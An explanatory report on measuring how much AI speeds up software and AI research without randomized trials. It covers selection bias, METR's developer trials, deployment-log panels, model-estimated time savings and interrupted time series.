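# Estimating how much AI speeds up software and AI research without randomized trials

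## Why uplift is a causal claim and why trials are getting harder

Uplift is the change in a person's or group's output that AI causes, compared with the same work done without AI or with an earlier AI. Companies that buy AI tools want to know how large it is for business reasons. Companies that build AI have a further reason, because if AI makes their own researchers much more productive, better AI may arrive sooner and speed up later work. Much of the measurement so far concerns programmers.

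The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. These trials became hard to run during 2025 because a growing number of programmers did not want to work without AI. Researchers have therefore turned to deployment logs, which are records of ordinary work: commits (saved changes to code), pull requests (proposed changes, which a colleague usually reviews), tool usage and transcripts of AI agents. Researchers using logs still have to estimate what the same people would have produced over the same period without AI, as they would in a trial.

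### Two outputs, of which one exists

Statisticians express this question with potential outcomes. Take a developer who uses an AI tool in March. Let Y¹ be the developer's output that month with the tool, and Y⁰ what it would have been without the tool. The effect of the tool is Y¹ − Y⁰. Only Y¹ can be observed, so no log contains Y⁰, the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Collecting more data does not solve it, because half of the potential outcomes are always missing, as the economist Scott Cunningham notes in the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*.

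An average effect over many people is within reach, given some assumptions. Write D = 1 for people who use the tool and D = 0 for people who do not, and E for an average. The average effect on those who use the tool is

$$E(Y^1 \mid D=1) - E(Y^0 \mid D=1)$$

A company can read the left-hand term from its logs. Substituting the output of people who do not use the tool for the right-hand term can give a wrong estimate, as the invented figures below illustrate in pull requests per month.

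| Developer | With AI (Y¹) | Without AI (Y⁰) | Effect | Uses AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | +3 | yes |
| B | 12 | 10 | +2 | yes |
| C | 9 | 8 | +1 | yes |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 | no |
| E | 6 | 5 | +1 | no |
| F | 5 | 6 | −1 | no |

The three users average 12 pull requests and would have averaged 10 without AI, so the tool gives them 2 more, an uplift of 20%. The non-users average 6. An analyst who compares the two groups sees 12 against 6 and concludes that AI doubles output. The gap of 6 has two parts:

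$$\underbrace{E(Y^1 \mid D=1) - E(Y^0 \mid D=0)}_{6} = \underbrace{E(Y^1 - Y^0 \mid D=1)}_{\text{effect on users: } 2} + \underbrace{E(Y^0 \mid D=1) - E(Y^0 \mid D=0)}_{\text{selection bias: } 4}$$

Selection bias is the difference in output that would exist between the groups even if nobody had the tool. Here, the more productive developers adopted it. Their skill is a confounder: it affects both AI use and output, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of AI. The average effect on users can also differ from the average effect on everyone. Across all six developers in the table, the average effect is 1, and a manager who made the tool compulsory would gain nothing in total from D, E and F.

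Selection bias can also hide a benefit. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* describes a doctor who has ten COVID patients and puts only the five who would benefit on ventilators. Those five gain an average of 4.4 years of life, but still live 0.4 years less on average than the other five because they were already much sicker. The logs of a team that uses AI only when a project is in trouble would show the same pattern.

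Random assignment removes the problem because skilled developers and troubled projects are as likely to land in one group as in the other. Without AI, the two groups would then have had the same average output, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so the selection term is zero on average. The same chapter compares a sailor who turns the rudder to cancel the wind with one who steers by dice. The skilled sailor's boat goes straight, so an onlooker would think the rudder did nothing, but its effect is obvious when the boat zigzags with the dice. Developers' usage records are hard to interpret because, like the skilled sailor, they choose when to use AI for a purpose.

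### Time, output, value and pace

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. Defining it means specifying whose output is measured, which tool they use, what the comparison is, and over what period. People quote at least four different quantities as "the" uplift from AI.

Time per task is the narrowest measure of uplift. A trial can compare the average time people take on tasks when AI is allowed with the average when it isn't. The result is a percentage change, which is negative if AI saves time. This differs from the percentage change in output. If tasks take 20% less time, people can finish 25% more of them per hour.

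Output per person, such as the number of pull requests or lines of code, is easy to get from logs. But AI can raise the count without anyone getting more done, since the same change can take more lines or be split into several small pull requests.

The value of output also depends on which tasks people choose to do. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it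 rises by 41%. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show that when a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to maximize value, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks, which is lowest, and the uplift on new tasks, which is highest.

The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. If pull requests used to take five hours and now take one, the three figures in METR's example become 67%, 124% and 200%. People then take on work they would never have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A person asked how long today's work would have taken without AI counts the full time those tasks would have needed. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings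 from coding agents* (METR, 2026) reports time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, which are a soft upper bound on uplift for a similar reason.

Research also needs experiments, computing power and judgement, which faster coding may not improve, so a laboratory's overall progress may speed up by less than its coding. METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, implies for its researchers. The rise is consistent with either a very large speedup in coding and a low value for the extra code, or a smaller speedup and a high value. The two cases imply different amounts of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective labour. Neither directly gives research acceleration, the factor by which AI progress outpaces an earlier baseline, whatever the cause.

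Each of these quantities also needs a stated comparison because, as Holland insists, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Comparing AI with no AI gives a different answer from comparing this model with the last one. If last year's model raised output by 20% over no AI and this year's raises it by 32% over no AI, the new model's uplift over the old one is only 10%. A laboratory that has just switched models may be able to detect that 10% in its logs, but it would be wrong to report it as AI's total contribution. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends both comparisons and gives the drawbacks of each. The comparison with no AI is getting harder because people increasingly refuse to work without it. Comparing successive models is more practical, but developers' tasks change once a new model arrives, and companies train new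 models on the kinds of tasks that are easy to test.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared the time developers took per task with and without AI. METR recruited 16 developers who had on average five years of experience with the open-source project they worked on. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix or features to add, mostly of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their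 screens and reported their own working time.

Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was the important step in this design. Earlier field trials, including those at Microsoft and Accenture, counted pull requests, which AI can increase without more work getting done. The choice of measure matters in the METR data, where developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work on tasks where AI was allowed (a difference that could be due to chance), yet those tasks took longer.

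The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and without a correction for this the slowdown would be 34%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

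In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking AI output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, and the size and complexity of the projects. They warn against applying the result to most developers, to unfamiliar or new code, or to later models. Models have since improved a great deal, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The finding about self-reports is harder to dismiss, because the developers misjudged even the direction of the effect after many hours of use.

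One participant told the researchers afterwards that they would probably not join another such study, because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

### The follow-up and what spoiled it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the newly recruited ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the central estimates a bad proxy for the real effect, mostly because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

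More developers than before declined to join or stay, because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. The trial therefore lacked the developers who expected the most from AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

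Randomizing the submitted tasks cannot correct for the tasks that developers leave out. Suppose AI shortens one of a developer's tasks from 10 hours to 9 and another from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the 10-hour task, even a perfect experiment will measure a time saving of 10%. The saving over both tasks is 63%.

Missing people and missing tasks thus both make AI look less useful than it is, provided that developers know where AI helps them. They may not, since the developers in the first trial judged this very poorly. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound, and adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

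Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably pushed the estimate in the same direction, because lower pay gives developers less reason to accept working without AI, though METR attributes the selection mainly to higher expectations of AI. The pay cut also makes the trials harder to compare, since the change from 19% slower to 18% faster among returning developers combines the effect of better tools with the effects of lower pay and of only ten of the original 16 developers returning.

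Task time is harder to measure when developers use AI agents in parallel. Developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finished, and some found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR does not say which way this error biases the results. Developers who count the whole wait make AI look slower than it is, while those who forget the short interruptions to check on the agent make it look faster.

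Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up mainly on long tasks, the remaining tasks without AI are too short on average, which again makes AI look less useful than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" and concludes that the true speedup is likely larger than the raw data suggest.

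### Three kinds of validity

Other researchers report similar trouble. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, software and other fields, nearly all of them randomized trials. The paper sorts the problems by the kind of validity at risk. Construct validity is how well a study's treatment and measurements match what the study is about. Internal validity is how well the assumptions behind a causal conclusion hold within the study. External validity is how well the result carries over to other people, settings and outcomes.

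The refusals and withheld tasks in METR's follow-up mainly damage external validity. Random assignment still balanced the tasks that entered the trial, but those tasks no longer represented developers' work. Unfinished tasks damage internal validity because they unbalance the groups after assignment. Running agents in parallel damages construct validity because reported hours no longer measure effort on a single task.

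The interviews add another difficulty. The treatment can change partway through a trial, which seldom happens in drug trials. AI companies update models and safety filters, often without notice. One interviewee described a model that began to refuse requests it had earlier accepted. If an update reaches everyone in the treatment group at once, the comparison with the control group may still be sound, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the study. If participants have different versions at the same time, internal validity also suffers. Both problems are more likely in longer studies.

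Spillover occurs when one person's AI use affects the output of people counted as not using it. Colleagues share code and tricks, so a control group may benefit from AI it never uses, which makes the measured uplift too small. Spillover can also make the measured uplift too large, for example if developers with AI send colleagues in the control group twice as many pull requests to review, leaving them less time for their own work. Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover from contamination, where people in the control group use AI against the rules. METR's first trial had little contamination, with three cases found in a check of 54 screen recordings.

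In its account of the follow-up, METR lists six other ways to study the question:

- shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, to get better compliance
- observational data, from totals such as the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code (about 4% in early 2026) to detailed transcripts
- questionnaires with more careful wording, along with studies of how people spend their time
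- experiments in which the researchers set the tasks
- tests of what AI agents can do on their own
- experiments that assign each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing.

Four of these still require people to work without AI or to judge what would have happened if they had. Assigning whole developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI stops developers from withholding tasks, but METR expects it to deter even more of them from taking part, and it makes effects harder to detect. Giving people set tasks stops them from choosing the work but is less realistic. Testing agents on their own avoids the refusals but leaves out the human.

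Observational studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but they bring back the selection bias that randomization removes. The severity of this bias depends on why some people got the tool before others. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in phases because they cannot supply everyone at once. If server capacity or geography determines the order, rather than enthusiasm, researchers can use the groups still waiting to estimate how the early groups would have done without the tool.

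## What deployment logs record and what transcripts can tell

To compare people who got an AI tool early with people still waiting for it, researchers need to know how much each person produced and how much AI each one used. Deployment logs contain millions of events, and researchers have to make several decisions that can change the result when they turn those events into the two figures. They can also have an AI model read transcripts of work with AI agents and estimate how long that work would have taken without AI.

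### From events to a table

A code repository's log records each commit's author, date and changed files. An AI tool's log records each request's user, time and number of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill by. Researchers usually combine the two in a panel, a table with one row per person per week or month. The rows below are invented.

| Engineer | Week | Commits | Lines changed | Tokens (millions) |
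|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 420 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 9 | 510 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) uses a table like this for five weeks of work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses one with a row per month for 802 developers at another software company, from January 2024 to April 2026.

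Researchers first have to match accounts, because the same person appears under different names in different systems. He et al. linked GitHub accounts to AI usage logs through company logins. They then removed bots, which they identified by account names, machine-generated branch names and repetitive text, and checked doubtful cases by hand. Bots made up about 38% of code review entries, so counting them would greatly overstate how much people review.

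Every event also needs a date. A commit has the date when someone wrote the change and a second date that can move when the change is merged. Agarwal and colleagues used the date of writing, since that is when the engineer used the agent. They also dropped the last six days of data, because some commits from those days might not yet have been merged. Keeping those days would have made output seem to fall at the end.

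Each row has to cover a period long enough to include both the AI use and the resulting commit. At JetBrains, the link between token use and commits was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days, which supports using weekly rows. Heavy AI use in rows without a commit made up 25% of all tokens with daily rows and 3% with weekly rows.

Engineer B's two rows show a problem with zeros. In week 1, B used AI and committed nothing, which is a real zero. In week 2, neither log has an entry, and B may have been on holiday. Agarwal and colleagues dropped 203 empty weeks like this out of 2,030, leaving 1,827 rows for 404 engineers. Many models use the logarithm of output, which is undefined at zero, so some statistical methods drop the real zeros too. He and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a model that keeps months without pull requests. If AI helps people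 finish something in months when they would otherwise have finished nothing, dropping the zeros hides part of the effect.

### Measures of output

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of output. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in 45 papers on AI coding assistants, though a typical paper used about five. Some papers measured "task completion time" with a clock, while others relied on people's opinions. The opinions tended to be more favourable to AI than the objective measures.

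A line of code no longer reflects the effort it once did, because an agent can write long code with many tests while the person does little work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organization where AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. An interviewee there had no way to put a value on the increase.

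Commit counts depend on habit, since one engineer may commit every small change and another only once a day. Comparing engineers with their own past removes the effect of stable habits, but habits may change when an agent does the committing. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, sampled 41 commits by the OpenHands agent, which added a median of 52 lines, and 58 human commits from the same projects, which added a median of 28. Commit counts are also a noisy measure of a week's work. Agarwal and colleagues first found that an engineer used 0.26% more tokens for each 1% rise in commits. When they used lines changed to correct for the noise, the figure rose to 0.48%.

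A pull request is closer to a finished piece of work, but its size can change too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, so counting pull requests misses part of the growth in code. A merge also became weaker evidence of human review, because the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues counted pull requests written rather than merged, since a merge depends on reviewers as well as the author.

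Releases are closer than commits to what customers receive, and gains in releases tend to be smaller than gains in commits. But releases are infrequent and produced by a whole team, so they are a poor measure of what one engineer gets done in a week.

Defects take time to appear, so the newest code seems to have fewer than it does. Researchers often estimate defects by counting reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) or searching commit messages for words such as "fix". Khosravani and Mockus checked one such keyword search on 288 commits. Of the commits it flagged, 91% were fixes, and it found 82% of all the fixes. Neither method can count a bug that nobody has noticed. More fixes may also be a good sign, if AI has made old bugs easier to repair.

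Hours per task is a sensible measure when people do one task at a time, but AI agents let them work on several at once. If a developer starts agents on three tasks and spends an hour moving between them, a time tracker running for each task records three hours of work. Dividing the hour by three corrects the total, but the resulting twenty minutes per task is an assumption rather than a measurement. The finished work may also differ when developers use AI. Some developers told METR (2026) during its follow-up trial that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI for the task.

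### Measures of AI use

The date someone receives a licence is a simple measure of exposure. The company usually sets this date, so it depends less on a developer's workload than the developer's own choice of when to use the tool does. But some people with a licence never use the tool, and others were already using it through a personal account. Comparing people by licence date therefore estimates the effect of offering the tool rather than the effect of using it.

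First use is closer to the second estimand. He et al. counted a developer as using AI in any month with at least one accepted line from Cursor, or any lines or spending in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their records begin in February 2025 for Cursor and July 2025 for Claude Code, so anyone who started before then would appear to have started later than they did. The timing of first use is also a likely confounder, because people may first try a tool when they begin a project that suits it.

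Token counts show how heavily people use AI, but they are a poor guide to what people get done with it. For the same engineer at JetBrains, a week with twice the usual tokens had only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use was 39 to 240 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. Most of the tokens are earlier text that the tool resends with every request, and the median request sends about 400 times as much as it gets back. Switching models can also change the count.

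Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of the tokens do not vary with the week's commits. These tokens may have gone to failed attempts, or to research and planning that never reach a repository. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff reported using a coding agent for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations. A study that uses commits as its outcome would miss any benefit from that work.

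Labels on individual commits look more precise because they seem to identify the AI's own work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes how to produce them for public projects. The researchers found repositories with configuration files for AI agents, then searched branch names and pull requests for signs of AI use, and commit messages for lines that name an AI as co-author. They carried the labels over to commits on the main branch, excluded known bots, and counted all other commits as human.

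That last step misclassifies any AI work that leaves no trace. Khosravani and Mockus combined several kinds of evidence to find 850,157 Claude Code commits in a snapshot from late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many studies do, would have found 3.3% of them. They could identify only 843 commits by OpenAI's agent Codex, although a separate dataset has 814,522 of its pull requests. Many projects merge each pull request as a single new commit, which can erase the agent's name. *Agent or Human?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to treat the number of labelled commits as a lower bound, and a "human" label as meaning only that no evidence of an agent was found.

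*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in the public repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. The true share could be far higher. At He and colleagues' company, which applies its own label for AI use, about 90% of pull requests had that label by April 2026, though the researchers could not see how the company decided which to label.

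Unlogged AI use usually makes the measured uplift too small. Suppose AI raises each user's output from 10 pull requests a month to 12, an uplift of 20%, and that users and non-users are otherwise alike. If a quarter of the supposed non-users use AI through a private account, their group averages 10.5, and the measured uplift is only 14%. JetBrains records requests to coding agents but not to chatbots, so this error can occur even with its detailed logs.

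### Two years of JetBrains logs

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large log can reveal a lot about developers' habits without establishing what causes them. The study analysed 151,904,543 events from the code editors of 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024. Half were AI users, whose devices had used the JetBrains AI Assistant at least once in every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. For each device and month, the researchers counted five kinds of action, each as a proxy for some aspect of the work. They also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

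| Aspect | Action counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% reported an increase |
| Code quality | debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 | 48% reported an improvement |
| Editing | deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% more, 50% no change |
| Reuse of code | pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% more, 44% no change |
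| Switching context | returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% more, 21% less, 53% no change |

In the logs, AI users typed more over time, but they also deleted more. Most survey respondents reported a productivity gain, which agrees with the logs. However, about half noticed no change in how much they edited or switched between windows, while both counts rose among AI users in the logs. The logs were anonymous and JetBrains recruited the survey respondents separately, so this mismatch does not show that any particular developer misjudged their own behaviour.

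The five counts are rough proxies. A fall in debugging might mean better code or less careful checking. Typing is a worse measure of productivity now than in 2024, because someone who hands a task to an agent may type little and still produce a lot of code.

Sergeyuk and colleagues state that their goal "is not to isolate causal effects". They acknowledge that AI users were more active in general and that some non-users may have used other companies' AI. They also required AI users to be active in each of the last seven months, but required non-users to be active only in the first and last months of the study. Someone who barely programmed in the summer of 2024 could therefore be counted as a non-user but not as an AI user, and this alone would make the AI users' trend steeper. The analysis fits one straight line to each group over two years and does not use the date each person started using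 AI, so it cannot show whether typing rose after that date or had been rising all along.

### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

A model can read the transcript of each task and estimate how long a person would have needed without AI. Dividing the total of these estimates by the total time spent with AI gives a time savings factor.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied this idea to 100,000 chats. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, nearly as good as the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although Claude saw only each task's title and description. Claude overestimated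 short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high overall. The chats also contained no record of the time people later spent checking or correcting the result.

Amy Deng of METR adapted the method to coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. One model shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful part of the work. It was instructed to count failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents as zero. To measure the time people spent, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents.

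The central estimates of the factor ranged from about 2 for one staff member to almost 12 for another. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but seven people are too few to separate its effect from other differences between them. In one task, which had a factor of 196, the staff member typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and the judge estimated that this work would have taken a person 13 hours.

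Deng checked the judge against 34 estimates by METR staff. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and the correlation was high (0.83 on a logarithmic scale). But nobody had done these tasks without AI, so the check compares a model's guesses with human guesses, and such guesses were badly wrong in METR's first trial. The judge's estimate was higher in most of the 34 cases. Deng also asked several staff members how much faster AI had made them on particular days, and all of their answers were below the calculated factor.

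Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar judge on public code. It took 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026 in OpenAI's Codex repository and focused on 41 core contributors. Three models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to write each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then spread those hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change.

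On 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. The share was about 1% in the next two quarters, then 5% in early 2026 and 8% in the second quarter of 2026. No engineer could produce that much in a day without AI, so these days would be strong evidence of a speedup if the estimates were accurate. The three models' estimates ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A day's work estimated at 25 hours with one model may be estimated at 10 hours with another.

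The rise over time is more reliable than the level, because a judge that always overestimates by the same proportion would still tend to show growth. But AI may have led contributors to write longer code with more tests, which would raise the estimates because the judge estimates the time needed to reproduce exactly what they merged. The starting figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 101 working days. Epoch AI did not know how many hours the contributors worked, so its result is not a time savings factor. It treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

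### From a transcript factor to a week's output

AI can save a large factor of time on the work recorded in transcripts but produce only a small gain over a whole week. For example, an engineer might work 40 hours, six of them with a coding agent whose transcripts the company keeps. A judge estimates that the work done in those six hours would have taken 18 hours without AI, a time savings factor of 3. If AI does nothing for the other 34 hours, the whole week's work would have taken 18 + 34 = 52 hours without AI, so the engineer's output is 52/40 = 1.3 times what it would have been.

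Now suppose that 6 of the 18 hours went into things nobody would have built without AI, such as a dashboard that is nice to have. If these are worth nothing, the useful output would have taken 12 + 34 = 46 hours, and the week's uplift falls to 46/40, or 1.15 times. If they are worth something, the answer lies between 1.15 and 1.3. Let s be the share of working time that the transcripts cover, f the time savings factor, and c the share of the judged hours that nobody would otherwise have worked. Counting that extra work as worthless, the output multiplier is

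$$1 + s\,[f(1-c) - 1]$$

Here s is 0.15, f is 3 and c is one third. The multiplier equals f only when transcripts cover all of a person's work and none of that work is extra.

One third is a realistic value for c. Anthropic found in a staff survey that 27% of the work people did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. In the sample that METR used to check its judge, one staff member said the same of work that made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

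The example also assumes that the judge's estimates are accurate. If they are double the true values, the 18 hours should be 9, of which 6 were for useful work. The week's output would then have taken 6 + 34 = 40 hours without AI, which means no speedup. If the estimates are half the true values, the same calculation gives a speedup of 1.45 times. Both errors are within the range that METR found for individual tasks, although errors on separate tasks partly cancel and METR's judge tended to estimate too high. It estimated times for a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished sooner. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count work that the person later undid.

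The hours actually spent are also easy to undercount. If someone reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing a message, METR's total leaves out that time. If the engineer in the example spent two of the "other" 34 hours checking the agent's work, the true factor is 18/8, or 2.25, and the week's multiplier before removing the extra work is 50/40, or 1.25.

Most of these errors make the transcript factor larger than the real uplift, so METR treats it as an upper bound. METR calls the bound "soft" because a few errors make the factor smaller. A message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes of work, and the transcripts leave out any time the engineer saves by using a chatbot for the rest of the job.

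## Interrupted time series for a tool that reaches everyone at once

A company can compare its output with its own past instead of asking people or models how long the work would have taken without AI. An interrupted time series does this for a change that reaches a whole group at once, such as a tool that every engineer gets on the same day. Researchers measure one outcome at regular intervals, fit a trend to the period before the change and project that trend forward. They estimate the effect as the gap between the projection and the actual outcome. Much of the guidance on the design comes from public health, where researchers use it to study laws and hospital policies.

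### Fitting and projecting the trend

The standard model, called segmented regression, fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

$$Y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t - T_0) D_t + e_t$$

Y_t is the number of changes merged in week t, and T₀ is the week the tool arrives. D_t is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The old trend starts at b₀ and grows by b₁ per week. When the tool arrives, output jumps by b₂ and weekly growth changes by b₃. The error e_t is the difference between week t's actual output and the trend line.

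The counterfactual for any week after T₀ is the old trend line, b₀ + b₁t, so the effect in that week is b₂ + b₃(t − T₀). This estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued without the tool, which no later data can confirm. Claims that a capability index has broken from its trend depend on the same assumption.

Suppose a company merges 100 + t changes in week t for the first 24 weeks. A tool arrives in week 25 and raises that week's total by 8, and the increase grows by 0.5 each week after that.

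| Week | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 133 | 8 |
| 30 | 130 | 140.5 | 10.5 |
| 36 | 136 | 149.5 | 13.5 |

The company averaged 112.5 changes a week before the tool and 141.25 over weeks 25 to 36, so a plain before-and-after comparison gives a gain of 28.75, or 26%. But output would have averaged 130.5 in those twelve weeks without the tool, so 18 of the 28.75 come from growth that was already under way. The true average effect is 10.75, or 8%. Segmented regression recovers it because the data here have no noise and the old trend would have continued. Growth without the tool is realistic, since in the JetBrains logs typing rose over two years even among developers who never used the AI assistant.

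Now suppose the tool does nothing, but the company, which had 50 engineers, hires five more in week 25. Together the new engineers merge 8 changes in their first week and 0.5 more each week after that as they learn the code. The weekly totals are the same as before, and so are the fitted coefficients. An analyst who sees only these totals cannot tell whether the tool or the hiring raised output. Adding a headcount term to the model does not help, because headcount and D_t rise in the same week and stay up, so the data determine only the sum of their effects, no matter how many weeks the analyst collects.

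Dividing output by headcount helps distinguish the tool's effect from that of hiring. If the tool caused the rise, output per engineer in week 25 is 133/50 = 2.66, against a projected 2.5. If hiring caused it, the figure is 133/55 = 2.42, which looks like a small loss until the new engineers catch up in about week 36. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) adjusts hospital admissions for population in a similar way. There is no such simple correction for a faster test system or a reorganization that arrives in the same week as the tool.

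### Why naive standard errors are too small

Real weekly totals scatter around the trend, and neighbouring weeks tend to miss it in the same direction. A code freeze before a release may hold merges down for three weeks running. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and often model it as

$$e_t = \rho\, e_{t-1} + w_t$$

where ρ is the share of last week's error that carries over and w_t is fresh noise. Ordinary regression treats every week as independent evidence. But three low weeks with one shared cause say less about the trend than three low weeks with separate causes, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one. For the average of a long series, the correct standard error is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the naive one. That is 1.5 times for ρ = 0.4 and 3 times for ρ = 0.8.

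Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated 800 scenarios, with 10,000 data sets for each. Ordinary regression estimated the jump and the change in slope correctly on average, but its standard errors were too small whenever there was positive autocorrelation, even in long series. Methods that correct for autocorrelation must estimate its size, ρ, and all of them underestimated it in short series. The Durbin-Watson test, the usual test for autocorrelation, performed poorly. With 48 data points and a ρ of 0.2, it detected autocorrelation in 7% of simulations and wrongly indicated none in 63%.

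The choice of method can decide whether a result looks convincing. Turner and colleagues reanalysed 34 months of infection rates from a hospital study of cleaning with bleach, and the p-value for the immediate drop ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method. They recommend ordinary regression for series of fewer than 12 points and restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates ρ with less bias, for longer ones. They warn that all the methods generally produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

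### Gradual uptake and comparison series

Segmented regression assumes that the tool has an effect from the first week. *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects* points out that many changes take time to reach people or to start working. Engineers may take months to try a coding agent and learn which tasks to give it. Analysts can leave out these phase-in weeks or fit a separate line to them, but either way they need to know when the phase-in ended. If uptake climbs slowly over half a year, the data show a steeper slope with no jump, and anything else that grows slowly could produce the same slope.

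Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide, before looking at the outcome, whether they expect a jump, a change in slope or both, and after what delay. Picking the best-fitting shape afterwards makes them more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect.

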